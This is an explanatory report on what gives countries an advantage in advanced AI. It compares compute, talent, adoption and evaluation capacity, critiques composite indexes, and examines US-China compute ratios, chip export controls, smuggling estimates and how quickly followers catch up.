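# Compute, talent or evaluation capacity: what gives a country an advantage in advanced AI

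## What counts as a national advantage in AI, and how it is measured

Governments treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of economic and military strength, and many now spend public money to secure a share of it. Most of the attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that train these models, called frontier developers, are nearly all in the United States or China. Other countries have responded with sovereign AI, a state's effort to control some or all of the chips, models, data and services it depends on. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts 184 such projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026.

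This spending rests on beliefs about which input decides who gains. Some people say it is computing power, while others say it is skilled people, the ability to test AI systems, or the speed at which a country puts them to work. Part of the dispute is about facts, but much of it arises because people use the word "advantage" for at least five different outcomes.

### How a frontier model is made and used

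A frontier model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or more adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, engineers give the model text with the next word hidden, measure the error in its prediction, and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. They repeat this across an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training reward answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as working code.

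Compute is the computing power needed to train and run an AI model. Specialised chips in data centres supply it by doing arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOPS, with a final S, means operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) puts the output of a standard cabinet of AI servers, which holds 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 128 petaFLOPS, or 128 quadrillion operations per second. Over a full day that comes to about 11 zettaFLOP, or 11 followed by 21 zeros.

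Training a model keeps a large cluster of chips under a fairly steady load for a long time. The load from inference, which means running the finished model, rises and falls with user demand and grows with the length of the task. An AI agent, a model that works through many steps using software tools, needs far more compute than a chatbot giving one reply. A country's stock of chips therefore limits both how large a model its developers can train and how many copies of that model can run at once.

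Chips are useful only with talent, meaning the researchers and engineers able to build, adapt or test advanced AI. Developers who lack chips or staff can also build on other developers' models through open weights or distillation. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone with enough compute can run it. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both tend to shorten the model lag, the time between one country reaching a level of capability and another matching it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites assessments that put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones by mid-2026.

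Nobody can tell what a model can do by reading its parameters, so people have to test it. Evaluation is structured testing of what a system can do, how reliably it does it and how it can fail. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Developers test their own models, and a few governments also run testing bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A state's evaluation capacity is the people, tests, access, compute and legal authority that let it evaluate AI systems and act on the results.

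### Five meanings of advantage

Talk of an AI "race" usually means a race to have the most capable model. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 goes further, claiming that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* disputes this. The claim combines the size of an industry, influence over rules and the eventual benefits, though different countries could end up with each. In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan, a former White House adviser, argues that the United States should build a technological lead over China, partly to gain time, and then use it to put safety first.

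A country's advantage in AI depends on how many copies of a model it can run as well as how good the model is. If two countries hold equally good models and one has ten times the inference compute, it can run roughly ten times as many copies to work on code, intelligence reports or drug candidates. Clancy and Naugle compare training to designing an aircraft and inference to flying the fleet. In that comparison, a country with an excellent model but little inference compute has a good design and few aircraft.

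A country can also gain an advantage through adoption, the spread of AI into everyday use by firms, public services and armed forces, even if the models were trained elsewhere. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion piece presenting an index of the whole AI economy, ranks China first and the United States tenth, although it says the United States dominates frontier AI and compute. The ranking is promotional and deserves little weight, but it shows how much a country's position can depend on how advantage is defined.

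A government may care most about keeping its access to AI. Segal warns that technology firms could deny weaker states data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. War can also cut off access. Clancy and Naugle describe Iran's drone strikes on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, which, together with damage to a third site in Bahrain, caused regional outages. The more common danger is dependence on a cloud provider that is hard to leave. Tran's *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) lists what a public service must do to leave: rewrite applications, move large datasets, replace identity and monitoring services, rebuild its adapted models and retrain staff. The state keeps full legal authority over the service but may have no practical way out. Few people propose to solve this by making everything at home. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty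 in the Age of AI* calls full self-sufficiency too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, impossible, and CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, prefers the term "partial sovereignty".

The last meaning of national advantage is knowing what AI systems can do. Segal observes that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, so a sudden jump in capability, or a weakness common to many systems, can catch a government unprepared. Tran asks whether a ministry can judge a system's performance independently of the company selling it. A state that can do so may refuse a bad purchase, or prepare its defences before a dangerous capability spreads. This knowledge brings in no income by itself, and it is useful only if somebody has the power to act on it.

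### Four positions on the decisive input

People who consider compute the most important advantage argue that a model's capability rises fairly predictably with the computing power used to train it, so the country with the most chips will train the best models and run the most copies. They expect talent and customers to gather where the chips are, and control over chip exports to become the strongest way to put pressure on a rival.

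The talent-first view is that money can buy chips, but only a limited number of people know how to turn them into a strong model. A country that trains, attracts and keeps those people can partly make up for scarce hardware with better methods.

People who put evaluation first argue that possessing advanced models gives a country no lasting advantage, because models spread too quickly through open weights, distillation and ordinary sales. In their view, the ability to tell which systems work and which are dangerous, and to act on that knowledge, remains scarce.

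Writers who put adoption first expect the gains to come from firms, public services and armies that reorganise their work around AI. They consider wide use over many years more important than a few months' lead in the best model.

Many of these claims could be true at once. The compute-first claim is mainly about the best model and the number of copies, while the adoption-first claim is about productivity and military effectiveness, so a chip shortage that hurts a country on one count may do it little harm on the other. The two positions do conflict over how easily followers can keep up. Segal argues that if model development continues to need huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and AI systems begin to speed up AI research, the gap may widen until middle powers can never close it. Adoption and evaluation would then both depend on what the leaders choose to release. If followers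 stay only a few months behind, the compute-first position is much weaker, at least for the first meaning of advantage.

### A model in which compute is power

Clancy and Naugle, at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, have diagrammed something close to the compute-first view. They use system dynamics, a method that represents a system as quantities linked by cause and effect and looks for feedback loops. Their smallest unit is the server cabinet, with its chips, electricity and cooling water. Cabinets fill data centres, whose combined computing power gives a national total in zettaFLOPS.

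In this diagram, shortages drive growth. Rising AI use increases demand for chips, power and water, and when demand exceeds capacity, planners invest in more. The new capacity arrives after a delay and allows more use, but if the investment comes too late, the shortage suppresses demand. Each input has its own delay, so a country with plenty of chips may still stall for lack of electricity. Skilled workers also limit growth, and a country can either train them, which is slow and expensive, or recruit them abroad. Adding a rival creates another loop, in which each side's gains prompt the other to invest, and perhaps to damage its opponent's inputs. Clancy and Naugle expect S-shaped growth that is fast at first and flattens once it reaches these limits.

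One proposal is to measure national power by the total zettaFLOPS a country uses, together with the number of frontier models it can draw on in the newest generation, the last three generations and all generations. Sovereignty is the share of that compute the country controls, so a country that uses 10 zettaFLOPS and controls 4 of them scores 0.4. A similar ratio is used for models. A country with one small domestic data centre and no foreign supply would score a perfect 1 on the compute ratio, so the ratio means little without the total.

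Clancy and Naugle assume that compute determines national advantage, so their work is not evidence that it does. They say that they treat power and sovereignty as following from total zettaFLOPS, describe their measures as notional, and leave the numerical simulation to later work. Their diagram also has no variable for testing. On the zettaFLOPS measure, compute used for a faulty model adds as much national power as compute used for a sound one.

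### How the rankings are built

Most published comparisons of countries are composite indexes, which combine many indicators into one score. The best known is the Global AI Vibrancy Tool from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The version described in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) compares 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups, or pillars: research and development, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure.

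They first rescale each indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest 100:

score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value) × 100

A country's score is a weighted average of its pillar scores, and each pillar score is a weighted average of that pillar's indicators. Every weight is between 0 and 10. For 2023, the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21.

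Each step in building the Stanford ranking involves a choice. The rescaling ties each country's score to the leader's. Segal puts the United States' share of global GPU cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. On a Stanford-style scale with a minimum of zero, China would get 20 points and no other country could get more than about 13, however large the differences among them. Where a country has no data, the Stanford team fills in the median of all countries. The default weights are the medians of those chosen by four senior team members, who considered education and responsible AI important but gave them lower weights because the data covered countries unevenly. The team also wanted to include the share of businesses using AI but dropped it because the surveys covered too few countries, so the ranking has no direct measure of how widely firms use the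 technology.

The choice between totals and figures per head matters even more. For the 2025 release, Aigazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings* lists Luxembourg first per person, followed by Singapore and the United States, although the United States leads easily on totals. Comparisons over time are also unreliable. AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports that India rose from seventh place to third between 2024 and 2025, but Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024) had South Korea in seventh place that year. The 2025 release used a streamlined set of indicators, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), so the team may have recalculated the earlier year, or the Indian outlet may be mistaken. Either way, the four-place rise is not a reliable measure of what changed in India.

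Other index makers use equal weights. Oxford Insights, a consultancy that rates governments' readiness to use AI in public services, weights everything equally, according to *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025), a survey of nine indexes. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) takes a simple average of four dimensions, and its indicators include fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the post. Equal weights are also a judgement. *The Emerging Geography of AI*, from Digital Planet at Tufts University, states as a hypothesis that innovation, capital, rules and data matter equally. The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, lets readers try other inputs with sliders, and Stanford's tool lets them change the weights.

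CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) catalogues government-backed chips, models and datasets outside the United States and China, but gives no overall score. Where budgets are public, the minimum for inclusion is low, at $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models or data. The index includes projects that governments have announced but not yet begun, so its total is a better measure of intentions than of working capacity.

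The measures discussed here almost entirely omit evaluation capacity. Puerta Pereira's breakdowns of the Oxford, IMF and Stanford indexes contain no indicator for whether a state can test an AI model. Stanford's responsible-AI pillar counts submissions to six academic conferences, and its policy pillar counts strategies, laws and mentions in parliament. The Oxford index includes cybersecurity and regulatory quality, which are at best loosely related to testing. CNAS excludes governance frameworks that come without investment in technology, so its catalogue could include a testing institute only for something like a compute cluster or an evaluation dataset. Prabhakar and colleagues come closest, scoring national AI policies partly on whether the responsible institutions can carry them out. They deliberately exclude compute, economic size and talent from the score. However, they assess documents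 and do not claim to measure enforcement.

### Two countries that change places

This table shows the effect of such omissions for two imaginary countries, Arvia and Belmar. The upper part gives their pillar scores, and the lower part applies Stanford's weighted average to those scores with three sets of weights, listed in the order compute, talent, adoption, evaluation capacity.

| Invented scores, 0–100 | Arvia | Belmar |
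|---|---|---|
| Compute | 90 | 40 |
| Talent | 70 | 60 |
| Adoption | 40 | 75 |
| Evaluation capacity | 30 | 80 |
| **Overall, weights 10, 6, 3, 1** | **73.5** | **53.3** |
| **Overall, weights 1, 1, 1, 0** | **66.7** | **58.3** |
| **Overall, weights 1, 1, 1, 1** | **57.5** | **63.8** |

Arvia leads comfortably when compute gets most of the weight. It also leads when evaluation capacity is left out (equivalent to a weight of zero) and the other three pillars are weighted equally. Belmar leads on the same data when all four pillars are weighted equally.

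If c, t, a and e are the weights on compute, talent, adoption and evaluation capacity, Arvia leads whenever 50c + 10t is greater than 35a + 50e. When compute and evaluation capacity have the same weight, their terms cancel, and Arvia leads only if talent weighs more than three and a half times as much as adoption.

An average also lets strength in one pillar offset weakness in another. Under the compute-heavy weights, one extra point on compute offsets a ten-point loss on evaluation capacity. Tran thinks an index should not treat technical capability and public accountability as substitutes, and his objection seems to apply here too, because a government cannot find out whether the system it has bought works just by acquiring more chips.

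## How computing power becomes national advantage

Anyone who ranks countries mainly by compute is claiming that compute leads to national advantage through a series of steps. A country uses chips and electricity to build clusters, uses the clusters to train strong models and then run many copies of them, and uses the copies to do work that makes it richer or better defended. It can lose much of its lead at any of these steps.

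### From chips to a trained model

Countries own many kinds of AI chip, so analysts convert them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

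A chip's peak arithmetic speed is an upper limit on how fast it runs in practice. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, and at that scale the chips spend part of their time waiting for data, according to Epoch AI's study of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Better networks and software reduce the waiting. Huawei tries to compensate for weaker chips by joining 384 of them in one high-speed system, while Nvidia's comparable rack holds 72.

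Clusters also need electricity. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because the servers, the network and the building use power too. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, about twice what New York City uses.

Developers have used these clusters for ever larger training runs. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. Developers also need compute for the smaller experiments that precede a final run, and those with more chips can test more ideas. If AI models take over some of that research, more chips will also let a developer run more of these AI researchers.

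A country's total computing power is a poor guide to what its best developer can train. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories. Google and Meta, for example, use some of theirs to choose which adverts and posts people see. A country with a small stock of chips can therefore train a strong model by concentrating them on a few projects.

### Lennart Heim's argument about AI employees

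In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), compute policy researcher Lennart Heim expected Chinese developers to match American models during 2025 and urged policymakers not to overreact. He drew a comparison with a manufacturer that has few production lines. It can make one flagship product, but it cannot make many, spread its costs over large volumes or experiment with new lines. Similarly, Chinese developers could train a competitive model without having enough chips to serve a whole economy with it.

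Heim then compares AI systems to remote colleagues whom one has never met. Each one uses computing power for as long as it works, so the number a country can employ depends on its chips. He puts the American lead in compute at roughly ten to one and concludes that the United States can employ proportionally more of them in fields such as drug discovery, logistics and AI research. Their output raises productivity and strengthens the economy that paid for the chips, so the lead compounds.

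His forecast of parity was a little early, since the leading Chinese systems were still some months behind in mid-2026. The argument still holds, because it requires only that the gap be small enough for quantity to matter.

This holds only if the two countries' models use about the same compute for the same task and firms have work to hand over to them. Heim partly accepts the second condition when he writes that the true measure of leadership may be deploying and integrating AI at scale. He treats that as a reason to value compute, but a country could have the chips and still be slow to use them.

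### Who has how much

Published figures for the American lead over China in computing power range from five to one to sixteen to one, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's figures for May 2025 are the total performance of known GPU clusters inside each country. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, gives the share of computing power that each country's firms control. The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and production data to work out where the compute supplied since 2022 has ended up. Heim's chart shows the combined capacity for research, training and deployment.

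| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Known GPU clusters, by location | about 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| RAND, 2025 | Total compute capacity | 77% | 12% | 6.4 to 1 |
| *The Myth of the AI Race*, January 2026 | Compute under the control of each country's firms | about 70% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Compute supplied since 2022, including Chinese-made chips | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |

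The common claim that the United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute comes from adding up the shares located in each country. Counted by firm ownership, their combined share is only about 80 per cent. Ownership is hard to trace, however, and Epoch AI's data list a significant minority of chips under "Other".

A count of known clusters also favours countries whose data centres are easy to find. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

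None of the four rows shows a ratio of ten to one. Heim's own chart works out at 6.4 to one, so "roughly 10 times" is generous. The United States has a tenfold lead in the number of data centres. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the American total at 5,427, more than ten times that of any other country, but this doesn't measure how many AI chips the sites contain. The figure of sixteen to one comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and refers to compute for training. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report on the institute's study, also gives its estimate that China can reach a total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including smuggled chips and foreign data centres. About 1 million of these are in foreign clouds, so a count by owner or location would assign them to other countries.

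The American share of new computing power is rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's import data, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Over the whole period, China received about 18 per cent of the chips but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, because its chips were weaker.

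H100-equivalents may even understate the gap in how many models can run at once. An AI agent repeatedly rereads a long record of its earlier steps, which strains a chip's memory more than its arithmetic. Epoch AI has an index of how many requests of this kind a chip can serve at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the results, one GB300 from Nvidia's Blackwell generation matches eight of the older H200s on this index. Blackwell chips supplied about 73 per cent of the world's capacity for this work in mid-2026 but only half of its peak arithmetic. The United States does not allow Nvidia to sell them to China. The index is a calculated estimate, however, and when Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a Chinese model, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput.

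### What a ten-to-one lead buys

Heim's argument can be written as a short formula:

tasks done per hour = compute for inference × share of time in use ÷ compute per task

Suppose the leading country has 10 million inference chips and its rival has 1 million of the same kind. The table starts with the assumptions that all chips are always busy and that each task takes one chip one hour, then changes them. All the numbers are invented.

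| Assumption | Leader's tasks per hour | Rival's tasks per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models need one chip-hour per task | 10 million | 1 million | 10 to 1 |
| The rival's model needs a third of a chip-hour | 10 million | 3 million | 3.3 to 1 |
| The same, but the rival's model succeeds only every second time | 10 million | 1.5 million | 6.7 to 1 |
| The rival's model needs a third and always succeeds, but half the leader's chips stand idle | 5 million | 3 million | 1.7 to 1 |

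An efficient model greatly reduces the leader's advantage but does not remove it. If the leader has ten times the rival's compute and both countries use all their chips, the rival would have to cut its compute per task to a tenth to do as much work as the leader. The leader could adopt the same efficiencies, and if it copied them completely, the ratio would return to ten to one. How long the rival can keep a saving to itself therefore matters as much as the size of the saving.

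The third row accounts for model quality. A slightly weaker model may be nearly as good for translating documents but much worse for a long programming job, where one early mistake can spoil hours of work. The gap between the same two countries could be 3.3 to one in work like translation and ten to one or more in work like long programming jobs.

### How the export controls are meant to work

The United States has tried to preserve its lead by restricting what China can buy. The controls apply at several points along the supply chain, so a Chinese firm that cannot buy a finished chip also has trouble making one. Early measures kept China from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of chips above certain technical limits, and a year later it tightened and widened the rule. Later controls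 covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

Epoch AI's study of Huawei shows how these restrictions combine. Without the newest lithography machines, Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC cannot print circuits finer than the 5-nanometre class before the end of the decade. Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, packs about twice as many transistors into the same area. Huawei can compensate by using larger pieces of silicon, or more of them, but each chip still needs fast memory, and Chinese firms make very little of it.

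Heim thinks chip export controls limit how many developers can work at the frontier and how many users they can serve. In his view, people are wrong to treat a good Chinese model as evidence that the controls have failed, because a country short of chips can nearly always find enough for one important training run. He also expects the controls to have more effect as clusters grow. He estimates that a Chinese developer might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, along with more electricity and more difficult engineering.

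US policy on chip exports to China has changed repeatedly. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by slightly altering its chips for the Chinese market, and Heim credits these chips with making the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, possible. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required licences for the H20, another chip designed for China, but it dropped the restriction in July. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to sales of the more powerful H200, and in January 2026 the department began to consider licences case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including that shipments to China could not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers and that each chip had to pass through the United States for independent testing.

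The Commerce Department's latest rule, issued on 16 November 2026 and effective from 19 November, concerns chips that never enter China. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than a small amount of compute (about 760 H100s). *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes the change as a landmark that the department is unlikely to enforce. As written, the rule does not cover Chinese firms that rent chips inside the United States.

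### What China bought, smuggled, rented and made

Legal chip sales to China have been smaller than either side of the argument expected. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family, which CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts at about 2 per cent of the company's revenue. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments, but gave no reason.

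Beijing had meanwhile restricted imports of the H200 to encourage firms to use Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. An H200 has about the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so those chips have roughly two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

Smugglers have probably supplied China with far more computing power than licensed H200 sales have. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled total in two ways. The first starts with court cases and press reports of chips that left legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gives about 700,000. The combined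 estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China at the time, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and the researchers assumed between 10 and 80 per cent. Trade records give some independent support. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

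Chinese firms can also rent chips located abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute supply and a third of what its developers could use to train the most advanced models. The second share is larger because rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese ones. If the November rule works, it will cut this supply.

Chinese chips have replaced only a small part of the computing power that export controls took away. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's, 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100. The version with faster memory may match a current Nvidia chip on memory bandwidth per dollar, so it is less of a handicap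 for running models than for training them.

Even this output depends on foreign parts. The controls failed badly in 2024, when TSMC made about 3 million chip dies that reached Huawei through a Chinese intermediary. Heim estimates that they are equivalent to about a million H100s. Huawei also stockpiled and smuggled Korean memory, which Epoch AI expects it to use up in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

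Some Chinese firms claim to need no foreign chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them, mainly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

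### What the controls have changed

The best evidence that export controls work is the kind of hardware China gets. It receives 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but about 10 per cent of the computing power. A large part of its supply has come through smugglers, intermediaries and foreign companies that rent out computing power, which adds cost and legal risk. Memory controls also limit Huawei, which designed one version of the Ascend 950 around slower memory, most likely because it could not get enough fast memory.

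Weaker chips also use more electricity for the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. That is about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with roughly 0.7 for the world's chips at the start of the year. The two figures may not cover the same equipment, so the real difference is probably smaller. The site has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

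It is much harder to show that the export controls caused the American share of new compute to rise, because American firms have bought more of it. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies will spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, against about $102 billion for the main Chinese ones. The American share was also climbing in the first half of 2026, just after Washington had loosened its rules on the H200 chip. Beijing caused some of China's shortage itself by turning away chips that Washington had approved.

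Export controls have not demonstrably widened the gap between the best American and Chinese models. American models lead by months, but they might have done so without the controls, and Chinese developers have also drawn on efficiency gains and distillation. The best-supported claim is that the controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China and have kept Huawei from making up the shortfall.

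### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) takes the compute-first position further than Heim does. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient for frontier AI and expects transformative AI systems by 2028. The paper describes two possible worlds in that year, which differ mainly in what American policymakers did beforehand.

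In the first scenario, the United States has stopped most chip smuggling, closed off foreign data centres and made distillation harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not match the capabilities American laboratories release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Allies adopt American AI, which enlarges the market and draws in more talent. The United States uses its position to bargain with Beijing over AI safety and trade.

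In the second scenario, the loopholes stay open. Chinese models are a few months behind, but Beijing compensates by spreading them quickly through its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba data centres run cheap, slightly weaker models across the developing world, which gives Beijing influence over the countries that depend on them.

Anthropic's reasoning depends mainly on two claims. The first is that better algorithms cannot substitute for compute, because researchers need compute to discover them. The second is that Chinese developers have kept up largely by getting round American restrictions. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate supports part of the second claim. The first is plausible, but developers on both sides can read published research, so one laboratory may need very little compute to adopt a discovery that took another thousands of chips.

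Anthropic also writes that talent, data and algorithms are "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". This implies that a country needs a minimum amount of compute, and Chinese developers who trail by a few months appear to have enough to build strong models, even if some of it reached them illegally. In the second scenario, China gains an advantage through adoption while its models are still slightly weaker, so the country with more chips does not automatically gain more from them.

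Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It competes with cheap Chinese models, and its own compute comes mainly from Amazon and Google. Stricter controls would raise its rivals' costs, a law against distillation would protect its products, and government support for American AI exports would enlarge its market. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but the scenarios deserve less weight than the measurements Anthropic cites. The American lead of about eleven to one that it also cites is a study's projection of the lead if Washington tightens the controls, not a measurement of the current lead.

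### Electricity, idle chips and slow adoption

China has far more electricity available for AI than the United States. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, puts its generating capacity at more than double the American figure and reports that it is adding capacity fifteen times faster. *The Weakest Link*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts data centre electricity use in 2024 at 140 terawatt-hours in China and 184 to 231 in the United States. Those totals cover all data centres, not only those used for AI. On these figures, the American lead in data centre electricity use was at most 1.7 to one, at a time when its lead in AI compute was at least five to one.

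Cheap, plentiful power can compensate for inefficient chips but not for a shortage of chips. At Horinger's rate, Huawei's entire output for 2026 would need under 2 gigawatts. China's data centres drew about 16 gigawatts on average in 2024, so the country could probably power many more AI chips than it can obtain. The United States faces the opposite risk, that it will have more chips than it can power. Nvidia's 2026 output, most of which will go to the United States, is larger than the world's stock at the start of the year. Even if the new chips need half as much power for each H100-equivalent, they will draw nearly 8 gigawatts before data centre overheads, about a third of the average load of all American data centres in 2024.

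So far, the main constraint has been the supply of chips. CNAS (2026) concluded in May that chip production had become a binding constraint on new AI computing capacity, with demand growing faster than many manufacturers had forecast. A contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, expects this to change after 2030, when China may have its own advanced lithography machines and American developers may run short of power. If so, China's electricity would matter much more.

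The CNAS finding also makes it unlikely that American firms are leaving large numbers of chips idle, as happens in the last row of the table of invented countries. But not all busy chips are doing the work of AI employees. Some train models, some rank adverts, and many answer requests from customers abroad. When an American data centre runs a model for a Brazilian bank, the United States earns revenue, but Brazil gets part of the productivity gain.

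Dotterrer's main objection is that AI ideas spread in weeks or months, so the advantage goes to whoever puts them to use first. He writes that a model that performs well in a Virginia data centre is irrelevant to a unit that cannot run it on its field hardware. Armed forces need chips that work on ships, in aircraft and at forward bases with poor communications, and a country's total computing power does little to supply them. He also thought that selling H200s to China would significantly erode the American lead in compute, since 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters mainly used chips of that generation in December 2025. Chinese import limits and Nvidia's withdrawal have so far prevented most of those sales.

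Some evidence suggests that paid use has followed compute so far. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, close to the ratio of Chinese to American computing power. The match may be partly a coincidence, because revenue doesn't include all use of Chinese models. Chinese developers charge less and publish many of their models, so companies anywhere can run those models on their own machines without paying the developer.

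## Why countries with less computing power stay close behind

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. One reason is that researchers keep finding better training methods, so a developer can match last year's best model with much less compute than its makers used.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest how fast the compute needed for a given level of capability falls. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined score from many benchmarks. DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth as much, to train V3, which came out in December 2024 and scores 133. Because V3 also scores higher, the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. Training compute itself grows 4.1-fold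 a year, so effective compute, which combines the two trends, grows about 11.6-fold a year.

A shortage of compute then translates into a delay:

delay in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(11.6)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 11 months behind, and one with a third is about 5 months behind. These estimates are based on a single pair of models and assume that the follower learns the leader's methods and that its compute grows as fast as the leader's. If its compute stopped growing, the follower would need more than two years to make up a tenfold gap through better methods alone. Chinese developers have mostly been less than 11 months behind, partly because the compute gap between individual training runs is often smaller than tenfold and because they have found ways to get more out of their compute.

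### Learning the leader's methods

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. Such a developer probably can't compete by inventing better methods, because AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments and the leaders can run far more of them. For example, Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and reasoning models, which work through a long series of steps before answering.

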